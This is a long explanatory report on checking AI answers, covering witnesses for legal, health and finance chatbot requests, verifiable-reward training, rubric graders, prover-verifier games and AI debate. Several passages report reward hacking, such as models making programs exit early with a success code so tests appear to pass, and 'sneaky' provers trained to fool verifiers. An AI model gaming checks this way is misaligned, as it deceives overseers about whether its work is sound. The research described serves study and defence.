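If the options are fixed and the goal is a number, an answer can come with a proof that nothing is better, like the prices in the savings example. The proof is even shorter for debts. Suppose someone owes money on a card at 20% and on a loan at 8%, and has money left each month after the minimum payments. While any card debt remains, every 100 that goes to the loan instead of the card adds about 12 a year in interest. Paying off the card first therefore costs the least, if the rates are fixed and early repayment is free. The proof doesn't apply to people who would rather clear the smaller debt first because finishing one motivates them.

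With investments, someone has to estimate the numbers that go into the proof. Suppose an investor puts a fraction w of her savings into a share fund and the rest into a safe account. She expects the fund to earn 4 percentage points a year more than the account, with a standard deviation of 16 points. A standard model scores each choice by its expected gain minus a penalty for risk. If her dislike of risk is 3 on the model's scale, the score is

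0.04w − (3/2) · 0.16² · w² ≈ 0.0104 − 0.0384(w − 0.52)².

A square is never negative, so no choice scores higher than putting 52% in the fund (w = 0.52). Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out the right side.

The expected excess return of 4 points is an estimate from past returns, and even 50 years of data leave a standard error of 16/√50, or about 2.3 points. The best share is 23% if the true figure is one standard error lower and 82% if it is one standard error higher. The risk aversion of 3 is also a guess, and changing it to 2 gives 78%. Each of these shares has an equally valid proof that it is optimal within the model, but none of the proofs shows that the model or its inputs are correct.

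Long-term plans have the same weakness. Saving 500 a month for 30 years produces about 416,000 at 5% a year but only 291,000 at 3%. A reader can check both totals in a spreadsheet but can't yet know what rate the savings will earn.

### Skill and luck

A later price shows whether a share went up, but it is weak evidence of whether the person who recommended it knew anything. Suppose a skilled fund manager beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and her results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points. She beats the market in about 63% of years, while a manager without skill does so in 50%. Someone who initially thought she was equally likely to be skilled or unskilled should raise the chance of skill only to 56% after one year of beating the market.

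Over n years, her measured average has a standard error of 6/√n points. A common test for skill requires that average to be at least two standard errors above zero. If her true average is 2 points, setting 2 = 2 · 6/√n gives n = 36 years. Even then she has only about an even chance of passing, because her measured average is as likely to fall below 2 points as above it. For an 80% chance she would need more than 70 years. Measuring her results monthly doesn't help, because going from years to months reduces the average gain more than the random variation.

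Checking many separate forecasts can show sooner whether a forecaster does better than chance. Someone who is right 55% of the time about whether a price will rise or fall needs about 400 independent predictions to be two standard errors above chance. But shares tend to move together, so predictions about 400 shares on the same day are far from independent.

A good forecasting record is also weaker evidence if someone picked it out afterwards. If 1,024 people guess each year for ten years whether the market will rise, each with an even chance of being right, on average one of them will be right every time. A fair test would start after the forecaster is chosen and count only predictions recorded in advance.

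A fund's fee takes much less time to check than its manager's skill. If 10,000 grows at 5% a year for 30 years, it becomes about 43,200. If a fee lowers the growth to 4%, the total is only about 32,400. The fee is in the fund's documents, and the user can check the calculation before investing.

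## How many requests could carry a witness

The legal, medical and financial tables grade types of request, but people ask some types far more often than others. Several research groups have counted what people ask chatbots, but none recorded whether a checker could confirm the answers. The frequencies below come from published studies, while the grades and the fractions based on them are untested judgements. Readers who disagree can substitute other numbers.

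### The calculation

For each type of request, multiply its share of the field by the fraction of such requests that could have a full witness, then add the results:

total = share₁ × fraction₁ + share₂ × fraction₂ + …

Doing this with low guesses and then with high ones gives a range. For example, questions about procedure make up 13.2% of legal conversations in the study below. If 5% of them could have a full witness, they add 0.7 percentage points to the total, and if 25% could, they add 3.3.

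For most types, a typical request has at best a partial witness, and the guess is that 0–5% of requests have a full one. The range goes above zero because a few requests are simpler than most of their type. For instance, most questions about emotional wellbeing have no full witness, but someone may only want the total score of a depression questionnaire. The guesses are higher for types where people often ask for a date, a sum or a listed fact.

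The guesses for "full or partial" are 70–95% when the answer mostly restates a source or a document, 30–80% when it applies rules to someone's circumstances or produces a new text, and 10–50% when the claims a checker could test seldom matter much to the person asking.

### Where the shares come from

Mohseni and Spanakis studied legal requests in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. An AI model picked out English conversations that seemed to have legal content, and the researchers added an equal number at random from those it had classed as non-legal. Another model labelled all 2,122 and found legal content in 1,367. Users mainly asked about rights and options in 52.1% of these, wanted an explanation in 21.4%, asked about procedure in 13.2%, wanted a draft in 10.0% and wanted a document reviewed in 1.4%. The other 1.9% included tasks such as writing a quiz about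 contract law.

The researchers oversampled legal conversations, so the sample can't show how common legal requests are. This may also have distorted the split between request types. At least 306 of the 1,367 must come from the half chosen at random, which represents a much larger pool of conversations, but they get no more weight than the rest. Human reviewers checked 200 conversations for whether the user wanted guidance and on what topic, but the model alone assigned the request types.

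*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot from January 2026. (The version in the journal *Nature Health* is titled *Public use of a generalist LLM chatbot for health queries*.) A model assigned one purpose to each conversation, so the shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Requests for general information, such as how a medicine works, account for 40.7%, and questions about particular symptoms and conditions for 18.9%.

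The study covers one platform in one month, January, when New Year's resolutions may bring extra questions about fitness. It probably also undercounts personal questions, because the model labeled doubtful cases "general information". For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be taking it or may just be curious.

HealthChat-11K, 11,000 conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected from WildChat and a similar dataset, has a rather different mix of requests. The most common are about treatment and lifestyle. About 10% fit none of the named types, and a sample of these included questions about the ethics of using chatbots for health advice and the legality of treatments in different countries. The two studies are hard to compare because Paruchuri and colleagues removed academic requests, which are common on Copilot. They also allowed several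 labels per message, so the estimate uses the Copilot shares.

For finance, Bilal and colleagues collected 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India had sent to ChatGPT or Gemini between August and October 2025. The participants were paid volunteers, most of them under 35. A model labelled each financial conversation with all the user's goals. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was about 0.7, so many individual labels are wrong.

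These labels overlap, so the American shares add up to 164%. Simple retrieval, such as looking up a tax allowance, appears in 39.8% of American financial conversations, and analysis of the user's own finances appears in 18.1%. Together, the two labels cover between 39.8% of conversations, if every conversation with personal analysis also includes retrieval, and 57.9%, if none does. For India the bounds are 41.9% and 56.1%, so the choice of country makes little difference to the range.

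### The estimate

The finance rows use the American bounds. The decimals are there only so that readers can reproduce the sums.

| Type of request | Share of the field | Could have a full witness | Could have a full or partial witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law: rights and options | 52.1% | 0–5% | 30–80% |
| Law: explanation | 21.4% | 0–5% | 70–95% |
| Law: procedure | 13.2% | 5–25% | 70–95% |
| Law: drafting | 10.0% | 0–5% | 30–80% |
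| Law: other | 1.9% | 0–5% | 10–50% |
| Law: document review | 1.4% | 0–5% | 70–95% |
| **Law, total** | 100% | **0.7–7.6%** | **44–85%** |
| Health: general information | 40.7% | 0–5% | 70–95% |
| Health: research and study | 11.6% | 0–5% | 70–95% |
| Health: symptoms and test results | 10.9% | 0–5% | 10–50% |
| Health: paperwork | 9.8% | 0–5% | 30–80% |
| Health: fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% | 0–5% | 30–80% |
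| Health: conditions and their care | 8.0% | 0–5% | 30–80% |
| Health: finding care, insurance, apps | 6.2% | 5–30% | 70–95% |
| Health: emotional wellbeing | 3.9% | 0–5% | 10–50% |
| **Health, total** | 100% | **0.3–6.6%** | **50–84%** |
| Finance: retrieval or personal analysis | 39.8–57.9% | 10–50% | 70–95% |
| Finance: everything else | 42.1–60.2% | 0–5% | 30–80% |
| **Finance, total** | 100% | **4.0–31.1%** | **46–89%** |

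Even on the high guesses, fewer than one in ten legal or health requests could have a full witness. In finance, as many as three in ten might, because people often want a number that a document or a calculation can settle. In all three fields, between just under half and nearly nine in ten requests could have at least a partial witness.

The number of requests that could carry a full witness is probably closer to the low totals. A full witness requires the user to state every relevant fact, and people write short messages. The median message in the legal study has 51 words, and few people could describe a judgment, its date, the parties and any later motions in a message that short. In HealthChat-11K, the average is 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 55% of conversations have only one message. In the Copilot study, about one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned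 someone other than the user, and the user may not know all the facts about that person.

Conversations also tend to mix requests, and a full witness has to settle everything someone asks. Bilal and colleagues found that 63.5% of American financial conversations included requests for information and 58.6% included requests for analysis or advice. These shares add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the conversations included both. A lookup in such a conversation may have a perfect witness while the question that prompted it, such as which mortgage to choose, has only a partial one.

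### Which guesses matter most

Uncertainty about a type widens the range of the total by the type's share of requests multiplied by the gap between its low and high values. In law, the range for full or partial witnesses is 41 points wide, and requests about rights and options account for 26 of those points. Lawyers who read a few hundred of these requests could narrow the range more than any further work on the other types. For full witnesses, the high total for law would double to about 15% if one in five requests about rights and options could have one, instead of one in twenty.

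In finance, the fraction of lookups and calculations that could have a full witness matters more than the overlap between the two labels. If the labels cover only 39.8% of conversations, raising that fraction from 10% to 50% raises the total from 4% to 20%. Assuming no overlap adds 9 points, and the small allowance for all other conversations adds the last 2.

The health total depends most on general information because it is the largest type. If half of those conversations were really about the user's own treatment or condition, the range for full or partial witnesses would fall from 50–84% to about 42–81%. The total for full witnesses would not change, because the guess for both types is 0–5%.

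Measurements could replace some of these guesses with little work. Mohseni and Spanakis have published their annotations, so two lawyers could grade all 180 conversations about procedure in perhaps a few days. For a larger collection, grading 200 randomly chosen conversations would estimate the fraction that could carry a full witness to within about 6 or 7 percentage points. That is much better than a guess of 10–50%, provided the graders agree on what counts as a full witness.

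### Requests from professionals

A professional who asks for the last day to appeal can usually supply the court's file and understand the witness. If this raised the fraction of procedural questions with a full witness from 25% to 60%, and the mix of requests stayed the same, the high total for law would rise only from 7.6% to about 12%, because most questions would still be about rights and options.

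The mix of requests probably changes at work, though not always towards ones that are easier to check. In the Copilot study, research and paperwork were among the most common purposes on desktop computers but among the least common on phones, where people asked more about their own health. Research and paperwork are good candidates for partial witnesses because a program can check whether a reference exists or a form is complete.

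Data from ChatGPT give less reason for optimism. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work requests into 165 activities from a US government database of occupations. Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) reports that decisions account for 21.6% of American work requests, and that advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. A decision at work, like one at home, often depends on what will happen next and what matters most. But these figures exclude accounts managed by companies, so they may not be typical of professional use. The tax and company-filing benchmarks can't show what is typical either, because their writers left out questions without a definite answer.

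### Counting by number or by stakes

The table counts a question about a tax allowance the same as a question about when to retire. Weighting by what a mistake would cost can give a very different result. Take 100 invented financial requests:

| Requests | Cost of a wrong answer, each | Total at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 lookups with a full witness | 20 | 600 |
| 60 other everyday requests | 100 | 6,000 |
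| 10 about mortgages or pensions | 5,000 | 50,000 |

Full witnesses cover 30% of these requests but only about 1% of the money at stake. If one of the 30 lookups were for the early repayment charge on a mortgage, and a wrong answer would cost 10,000, the covered share of the money would rise to about 16%. A weighted estimate therefore depends heavily on a few expensive requests, and a study of ordinary conversations may include too few of them to measure.

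Some requests with full witnesses are serious, as Keith Bowles's missed appeal deadline showed. A person with chest pain also has a great deal at stake, but the best witness may be a test result that arrives hours later. So it makes sense to build checkers first for deadlines and doses where mistakes could do serious harm, even if people seldom ask about them.

Users also seem to struggle more with the harder types of request. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) examines how often people repeated or rephrased a prompt in about 43,100 financial and 41,500 health conversations. In finance, after adjusting for topic and other features, the odds of a repeated prompt were about twice as high in conversations involving complex research and about 1.6 times as high in those involving analysis of the user's own finances. Simple retrieval was associated with less difficulty.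 A repeated prompt doesn't prove that an answer was wrong, but the pattern suggests that users need the most help with requests that are harder to certify than a lookup.

### The three fields within all chatbot use

The 84,600 conversations came from a collection of about 395,000 by American users, so finance and health each made up roughly 11% of it. Bilal and colleagues, working with much of the same data, put finance at 5.1%, but they counted only conversations that mentioned a financial product or service. By their count, financial requests with a full witness would make up between 0.2% and 1.6% of all conversations. Health requests with a full witness would add less than 1%.

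In OpenAI Signals, the largest current dataset on chatbot use, a model sorts a million ChatGPT messages a month by topic. Practical guidance was the largest topic in September 2026 at 28.1%, followed by writing at 21.4% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring and questions about health and fitness. Requests for information make up about another fifth (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Law and finance have no topic of their own, so the data can't show how common they are.

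The requests with the best witnesses are a small and shrinking share of the messages in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Programming, mathematics and data analysis, where exact checkers work best, fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. Over the same period, work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. These figures can't establish whether people now write less code with AI, because the dataset excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. Rijo adds that it leaves out people who deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data.

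Partial witnesses could matter for many more requests, because chatbots make factual claims even when nobody has asked for facts. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many conversations contain a claim worth checking against an outside source. The researchers took 3,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out mathematics and coding, and used two automatic methods to extract claims from the chatbot's replies. One method found claims in 45.1% of conversations and the other in 79.0%. The researchers then reviewed 100 claims from each method by hand and judged 40% and 64% of them worth checking.

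Multiplying these figures gives a cautious estimate that 18% or 51% of conversations, depending on the method, contain such a claim. When an AI model judged every claim, the figure reached 76.4%. Only about a third of the users' messages were requests for information. In one conversation, a user asked for a fake lawsuit over a punch in an Ontario park, and the chatbot cited a "Torture Act" that doesn't exist. The error may have done no harm because the lawsuit was fake, but the same invention in a real complaint could be expensive.

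The number of claims also affects how long checking takes. The average conversation contained between 3.4 and 27.8 claims worth checking, depending on the methods used to find and judge them. At two minutes per claim, checking would take between 7 minutes and almost an hour, for replies that take a few minutes to read. Even if each claim had a witness that was quick to check, checking them all by hand could take longer than most people would spend.

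## Training with exact checkers, rubrics and model graders

Few of the public's requests could have a full witness, but exact checkers can still improve the answers people get, because AI companies use these checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an exact check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key or running a program on test cases.

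Suppose the training problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198.

1. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the key, 18. Say three solutions match and get a reward of 1, and the other five get 0.
3. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting it leaves 0.625 for each accepted solution and −0.375 for each rejected one.
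4. Training adjusts the model so that the words of the accepted solutions become slightly more probable and the words of the rejected ones slightly less.

If the eight solutions are all correct or all wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can help.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that RLVR needs problems whose solutions a program can compare with a known answer. Only the trainer has this answer key, so a model trained this way may be right more often without giving a user with a new question any way to check its answer. The program checks only the final answer, so a solution with a mistake in the middle and the right number at the end gets the full reward.

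### The verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" (2025) states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable for this training: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

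His evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also points out that a benchmark that didn't meet them would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, so we can't use them to tell how much slower progress on such tasks would have been.

The words "possible to solve" also make the prediction difficult to refute. Anyone can check the factors of a 600-digit number with one multiplication, but a model that never finds them gets a reward of zero for every attempt and has nothing to learn from. The tax returns in the previous tests are a better challenge to the law. A program can instantly compare every line with the right answer, yet GPT-6 completed only 38% of the returns correctly without help. This result doesn't refute the law if nobody has trained the model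 intensively on tax returns, since the law concerns how easy that training would be and is a poor guide to what a model can already do.

Models have also improved at tasks without an exact checker. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, its GPT-4o model from August 2024 scored 32% and its o3 model from April 2025 scored 60%. An approximate grader was enough to measure that progress, and such graders can also supply rewards. The law is more plausible as a claim about how fast AI learns a task than about whether it can learn the task at all.

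### Training a model to prove its answer

A trainer can also reward a model for supplying a witness. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues did this for greatest common divisors in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), published at a conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. Their small model received two numbers up to 10,000 and had to output the divisor and two multipliers. For 252 and 198, for example, the multipliers 4 and −5 prove that 18 is correct. The checker was an ordinary program that never accepts a wrong divisor, whatever the multipliers.

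| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Examples of answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards from the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show steps of Euclid's method | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After training on examples with proofs, the model gave a correct answer but failed to prove it for nearly four in ten pairs of numbers. Rewards from the checker narrowed this gap slowly. Training on examples that included the intermediate steps of Euclid's method nearly closed it, and the model also produced valid proofs for pairs that need more steps than those examples had shown.

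Amit and colleagues' method works only with an exact specification and a handwritten checker. They also had to train a separate model for each kind of problem.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make ordinary written solutions easier to check. They trained a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, on school mathematics problems. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then learns a helpful role, which is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, which is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so the same tricks stop convincing it.

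In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution claimed that 5 · 9 = 36. Two rounds later, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 5 · 15 = 75. All the arithmetic in that solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

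In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds to judge each one made nearly twice as many errors as before. Training with the prover-verifier game kept solutions as easy to judge as they had been at the start, but accuracy rose only half as much. They call this lost accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid it by training one model only for correctness and a second to rewrite the first model's solutions so they are easy to check, without changing the answer.

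The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and when it was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge.

This verifier learned from examples and can accept a wrong answer, so it is not a checker in the strict sense. The researchers tested it against several attacks, but no finite set of attacks can prove it sound. The people who judged the solutions can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most research on checking AI answers either uses the check for training or assumes that whoever checks them makes no errors.

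### Reference answers and rubrics

Many questions have a known answer that people can phrase in many ways, so a program that compares text would reject good responses. Trainers and testers then use a model as the grader. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that model graders are much more reliable when they can see the right answer. On mathematics problems, they measured agreement with the true grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 when it judged responses unaided and 0.98 when it only had to decide whether a response matched the reference answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with the reference answer.

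Advice seldom has a single reference answer, so experts write a rubric instead. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply to each should include or avoid. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In an invented example in the same format, a user writes that her 70-year-old father fainted this morning but feels fine now, and asks whether he needs a doctor. The chatbot tells her to have him examined today, asks which medicines he takes, and adds that the cause was certainly dehydration.

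| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a medical examination the same day | 10 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that would call for an ambulance, such as chest pain | 8 | No |
| Asks about his medicines | 5 | Yes |
| Uses words a non-specialist can follow | 2 | Yes |
| Claims to know the cause | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 5 + 2 − 8 = 9 points out of a possible 25, or 36%. A model grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion, which is much easier than deciding whether the advice is good. The physicians have already done the harder part by choosing the criteria and their weights. If they had left out the ambulance criterion, the same reply would have scored 9/17, or 53%.

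OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. The grader's F1 score was about 0.71, and it agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another. The comparison is good evidence that the grader can apply a rubric, but it doesn't test whether following the rubric makes patients healthier.

PRBench, which Scale AI released in November 2025, does the same for law and finance. It has 1,100 tasks and more than 19,000 criteria, written by 182 professionals. On the hardest tasks, the best of 20 models earned 39% of the points in finance and 37% in law. As in the corporate tax and company-filing tests, partial credit can hide a serious error. A memo that meets nine criteria but overlooks the filing deadline may score well, even though the client could lose the case because of it.

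Rubrics can also supply rewards for training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model this way and raised its HealthBench score by 14.6% on the full test and 25.4% on the part with the most widely agreed criteria. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) used rubrics or hints to steer a model as it wrote its reply, and report gains of up to 26.5% on HealthBench's hard questions. If the same rubric guides and grades a reply, part of such a gain comes from access to the grading criteria. A deployed chatbot could have that advantage only if someone could write a suitable rubric for each new question.

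### When models check better than they answer

Model graders are useful for training and filtering only if they can recognise good answers more reliably than the model can produce them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Does Verification Pay Off*, using 37 open models and nine kinds of task. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a grader accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers, or 82%, are correct. Asking the model again until the grader accepts an answer would raise accuracy from 60% towards 82%.

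Checking answers gave the largest gains, relative to problem difficulty, on sudokus, satisfiability problems and school mathematics, and smaller gains on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Models gained little from checking their own answers because they tended to accept mistakes that resembled their own reasoning. A checking model from a different family helped more. The strongest models also had less to gain from a further check, since they already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models but in only 1–2% of those from two older families.

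Multiplying two tables of numbers (matrices) also gave little gain. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shortcut for checking the product, but Rūsiņš Freivalds found one in the 1970s. To check whether A · B = C, one picks a random column of numbers r and compares A · (B · r) with C · r. On large tables, this takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a few repetitions with new random columns make an undetected error very unlikely. The shortcut saves little on small tables, and it helps only if the model uses it.

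Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are harder to check than final answers, because every step has to be correct. Pandit and colleagues had experts spend more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models had written for recent competition problems. They then asked 29 models to grade the same steps. GPT-5 scored 86.5% on a scale where guessing gets 50%, while GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%. The weaker models failed mainly because they accepted nearly every step. When asked for the first mistake in a solution, GPT-5 scored only 70.6%.

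Even so, a model can be better at judging proofs than at writing them. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct, but it scored 78% at deciding whether whole solutions were correct. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since guessing would score 50% on the second task. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A trainer can avoid relying on a model's assessment of the steps by asking for proofs in Lean.

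### Why memory gives a checker no advantage

Unlike a completed sudoku, the claim "the limit is 2,300 a month" contains no evidence that it is right, and "the limit is 2,200 a month" looks just as plausible. A checker working from memory can choose between them only if it has the correct limit memorized, in which case it could have answered the question itself, so checking saves no search or calculation. Checking is easier than answering only when the checker is given a source, because it then only has to compare the claimed figure with the one in the source.

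This argument is about what the claim contains, but models can still recognise some facts they fail to recall, as people do with names. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right answer before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to confirm the answer faded more slowly than their ability to produce it.

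The same thing happens with real facts that appear only occasionally in training data. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one in 80% of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88%. Suppose Alice remembers a score correctly, Bob remembers it wrongly, and both ask the model. It accepts only Alice's score in about 70% of cases (0.80 · 0.88), only Bob's in about 2%, both in 10% and neither in 18%. This is better than asking for the score directly, but the improvement depends on the model having a faint memory of the score. The models did badly with old lottery numbers, both when asked to recall them and when asked to check them.

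Updated facts are a greater problem for legal and financial requests. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A model with this fault could correctly state this year's income limit for a benefit, then confirm last year's limit as correct too if a user mentions it.

A correct check can also fail to affect the answer. Suppose a faulty calculator returns 137 for 4 · 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on cases where a tool or person supplies a wrong answer like this. They separately asked the models whether the supplied answer was valid. On logic problems, models still used between 93% and 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected when asked. A developer who wants a check to affect the answer should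 therefore have a separate program block rejected answers, instead of trusting the model to act on its own verdict.

### When the score rises and quality doesn't

Training rewards a model for whatever the grader accepts, even when the grader is wrong. If a grader scores long answers slightly higher, the model learns to write long answers. At first the score and the true quality rise together, because the easiest way to score better is to answer better. Later the model's answers exploit more of the grader's mistakes, and quality stops rising or falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

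Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2023. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they let a large "gold" model stand in for the truth and trained smaller graders to imitate it. They then optimised answers against a small grader and tracked the gold model's score. When they simply picked the small grader's favourite from many answers, the gold score followed the formula

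quality = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the grader's errors take over. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it reaches 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to 0 at d = 10, although the small grader's score has risen all the way. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger graders allowed quality to climb higher before it turned.

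Motwani and colleagues found a similar split in 2026 when they trained a model to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the reward rose nearly to its maximum, but the stories didn't consistently win more comparisons against the original model's. To address this, they added a new grading criterion every 100 training steps. An unchanging copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria, each older one gets 1/8.

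With this method, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps, whereas earlier methods stalled within a few hundred. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. The method's advantage over a fixed rubric depends on the test. In one set of comparisons, the model trained with the new method beat the original model 73.9% of the time, while the one trained with a fixed rubric beat it 57.5% of the time. On another writing benchmark, the two scored 80.9 and 80.3, and the original scored 77.0.

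Another remedy is to retrain the grader on answers that fooled it, as the prover-verifier game does in every round. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers by training new provers solely to raise the verifier's score. They counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Attacks on those with a hundredth failed after the first round, at least within the 8,000 training steps tried. Retraining requires knowing which answers were wrong, and nobody knows that for most advice.

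An exact check can also be exploited if it tests the wrong thing. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models being trained on programming tasks had learned to make a program quit early with the exit code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. The check accepted anything that ended with that code, whether or not the software worked.

### Whether the training carries over

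If training on mathematics also made models better at legal or medical advice, a shortage of exact checkers in those fields would matter less. The best direct evidence comes from Maggie Huan and colleagues, who compared more than 20 models in 2025 and also trained versions of one model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved the model on other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at tasks that need little reasoning. But most of the other tasks, such as science questions and programming, had definite answers, so the study provides little evidence about advice.

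Lu and colleagues found that after reasoning training, Qwen models became better at checking answers from other model families, though they gained less from checking their own. Better graders could improve training on tasks that have only a rubric.

Multiple-choice exams in medicine and law provide exact rewards, but a model can score well by spotting patterns in the options. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to pick the right answers on a broad knowledge test without seeing the questions. It was right 41% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Rewarding a model for choosing the right option could therefore teach it habits that are useless to a patient, who describes a symptom and offers no options.

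Motwani and colleagues cite research showing that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks has widened as companies have done more training with exact rewards. This training could still improve performance on open-ended tasks, only more slowly, but the widening gap counts against the hope that training on mathematics will be enough. The rise in HealthBench scores from GPT-4o to o3 can't show whether the training carries over, because the two models differ in much more than their training on checkable problems. A fair test would train two copies of a model identically except for the exact rewards, and have lawyers or doctors compare their advice without knowing which copy wrote it.

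## Debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge

A rubric helps only if the people who write it know what a good answer contains. If an AI system knows more than anyone who could grade it, a person can still question it or have an equally capable system argue against it.

Interactive proofs can establish some claims for which no short written proof is known. In an interactive proof, a prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may lie, tries to convince a verifier, who has only polynomial time but can make random choices. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability. In the sum-check protocol, for example, the verifier confirms that a formula has no solutions by asking the prover about random values.

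Adi Shamir proved that IP, the class of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs, equals PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP and co-NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. A winning strategy has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do, so it can be far too long to write down.

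The theorem requires a mathematically exact question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that it fails if the computation may consult a "black box", such as a person's judgement. Because the checker in the sum-check protocol had the formula, it could set x to 5 even though x stood for "true" or "false". A person's judgement can't be checked this way, since a lawyer can't give an opinion on a clause in which a true-or-false fact has the value 5.

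### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems. Both see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is mainly a training method. The systems practise against each other with the verdicts as rewards, and a user may later see an answer without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question.

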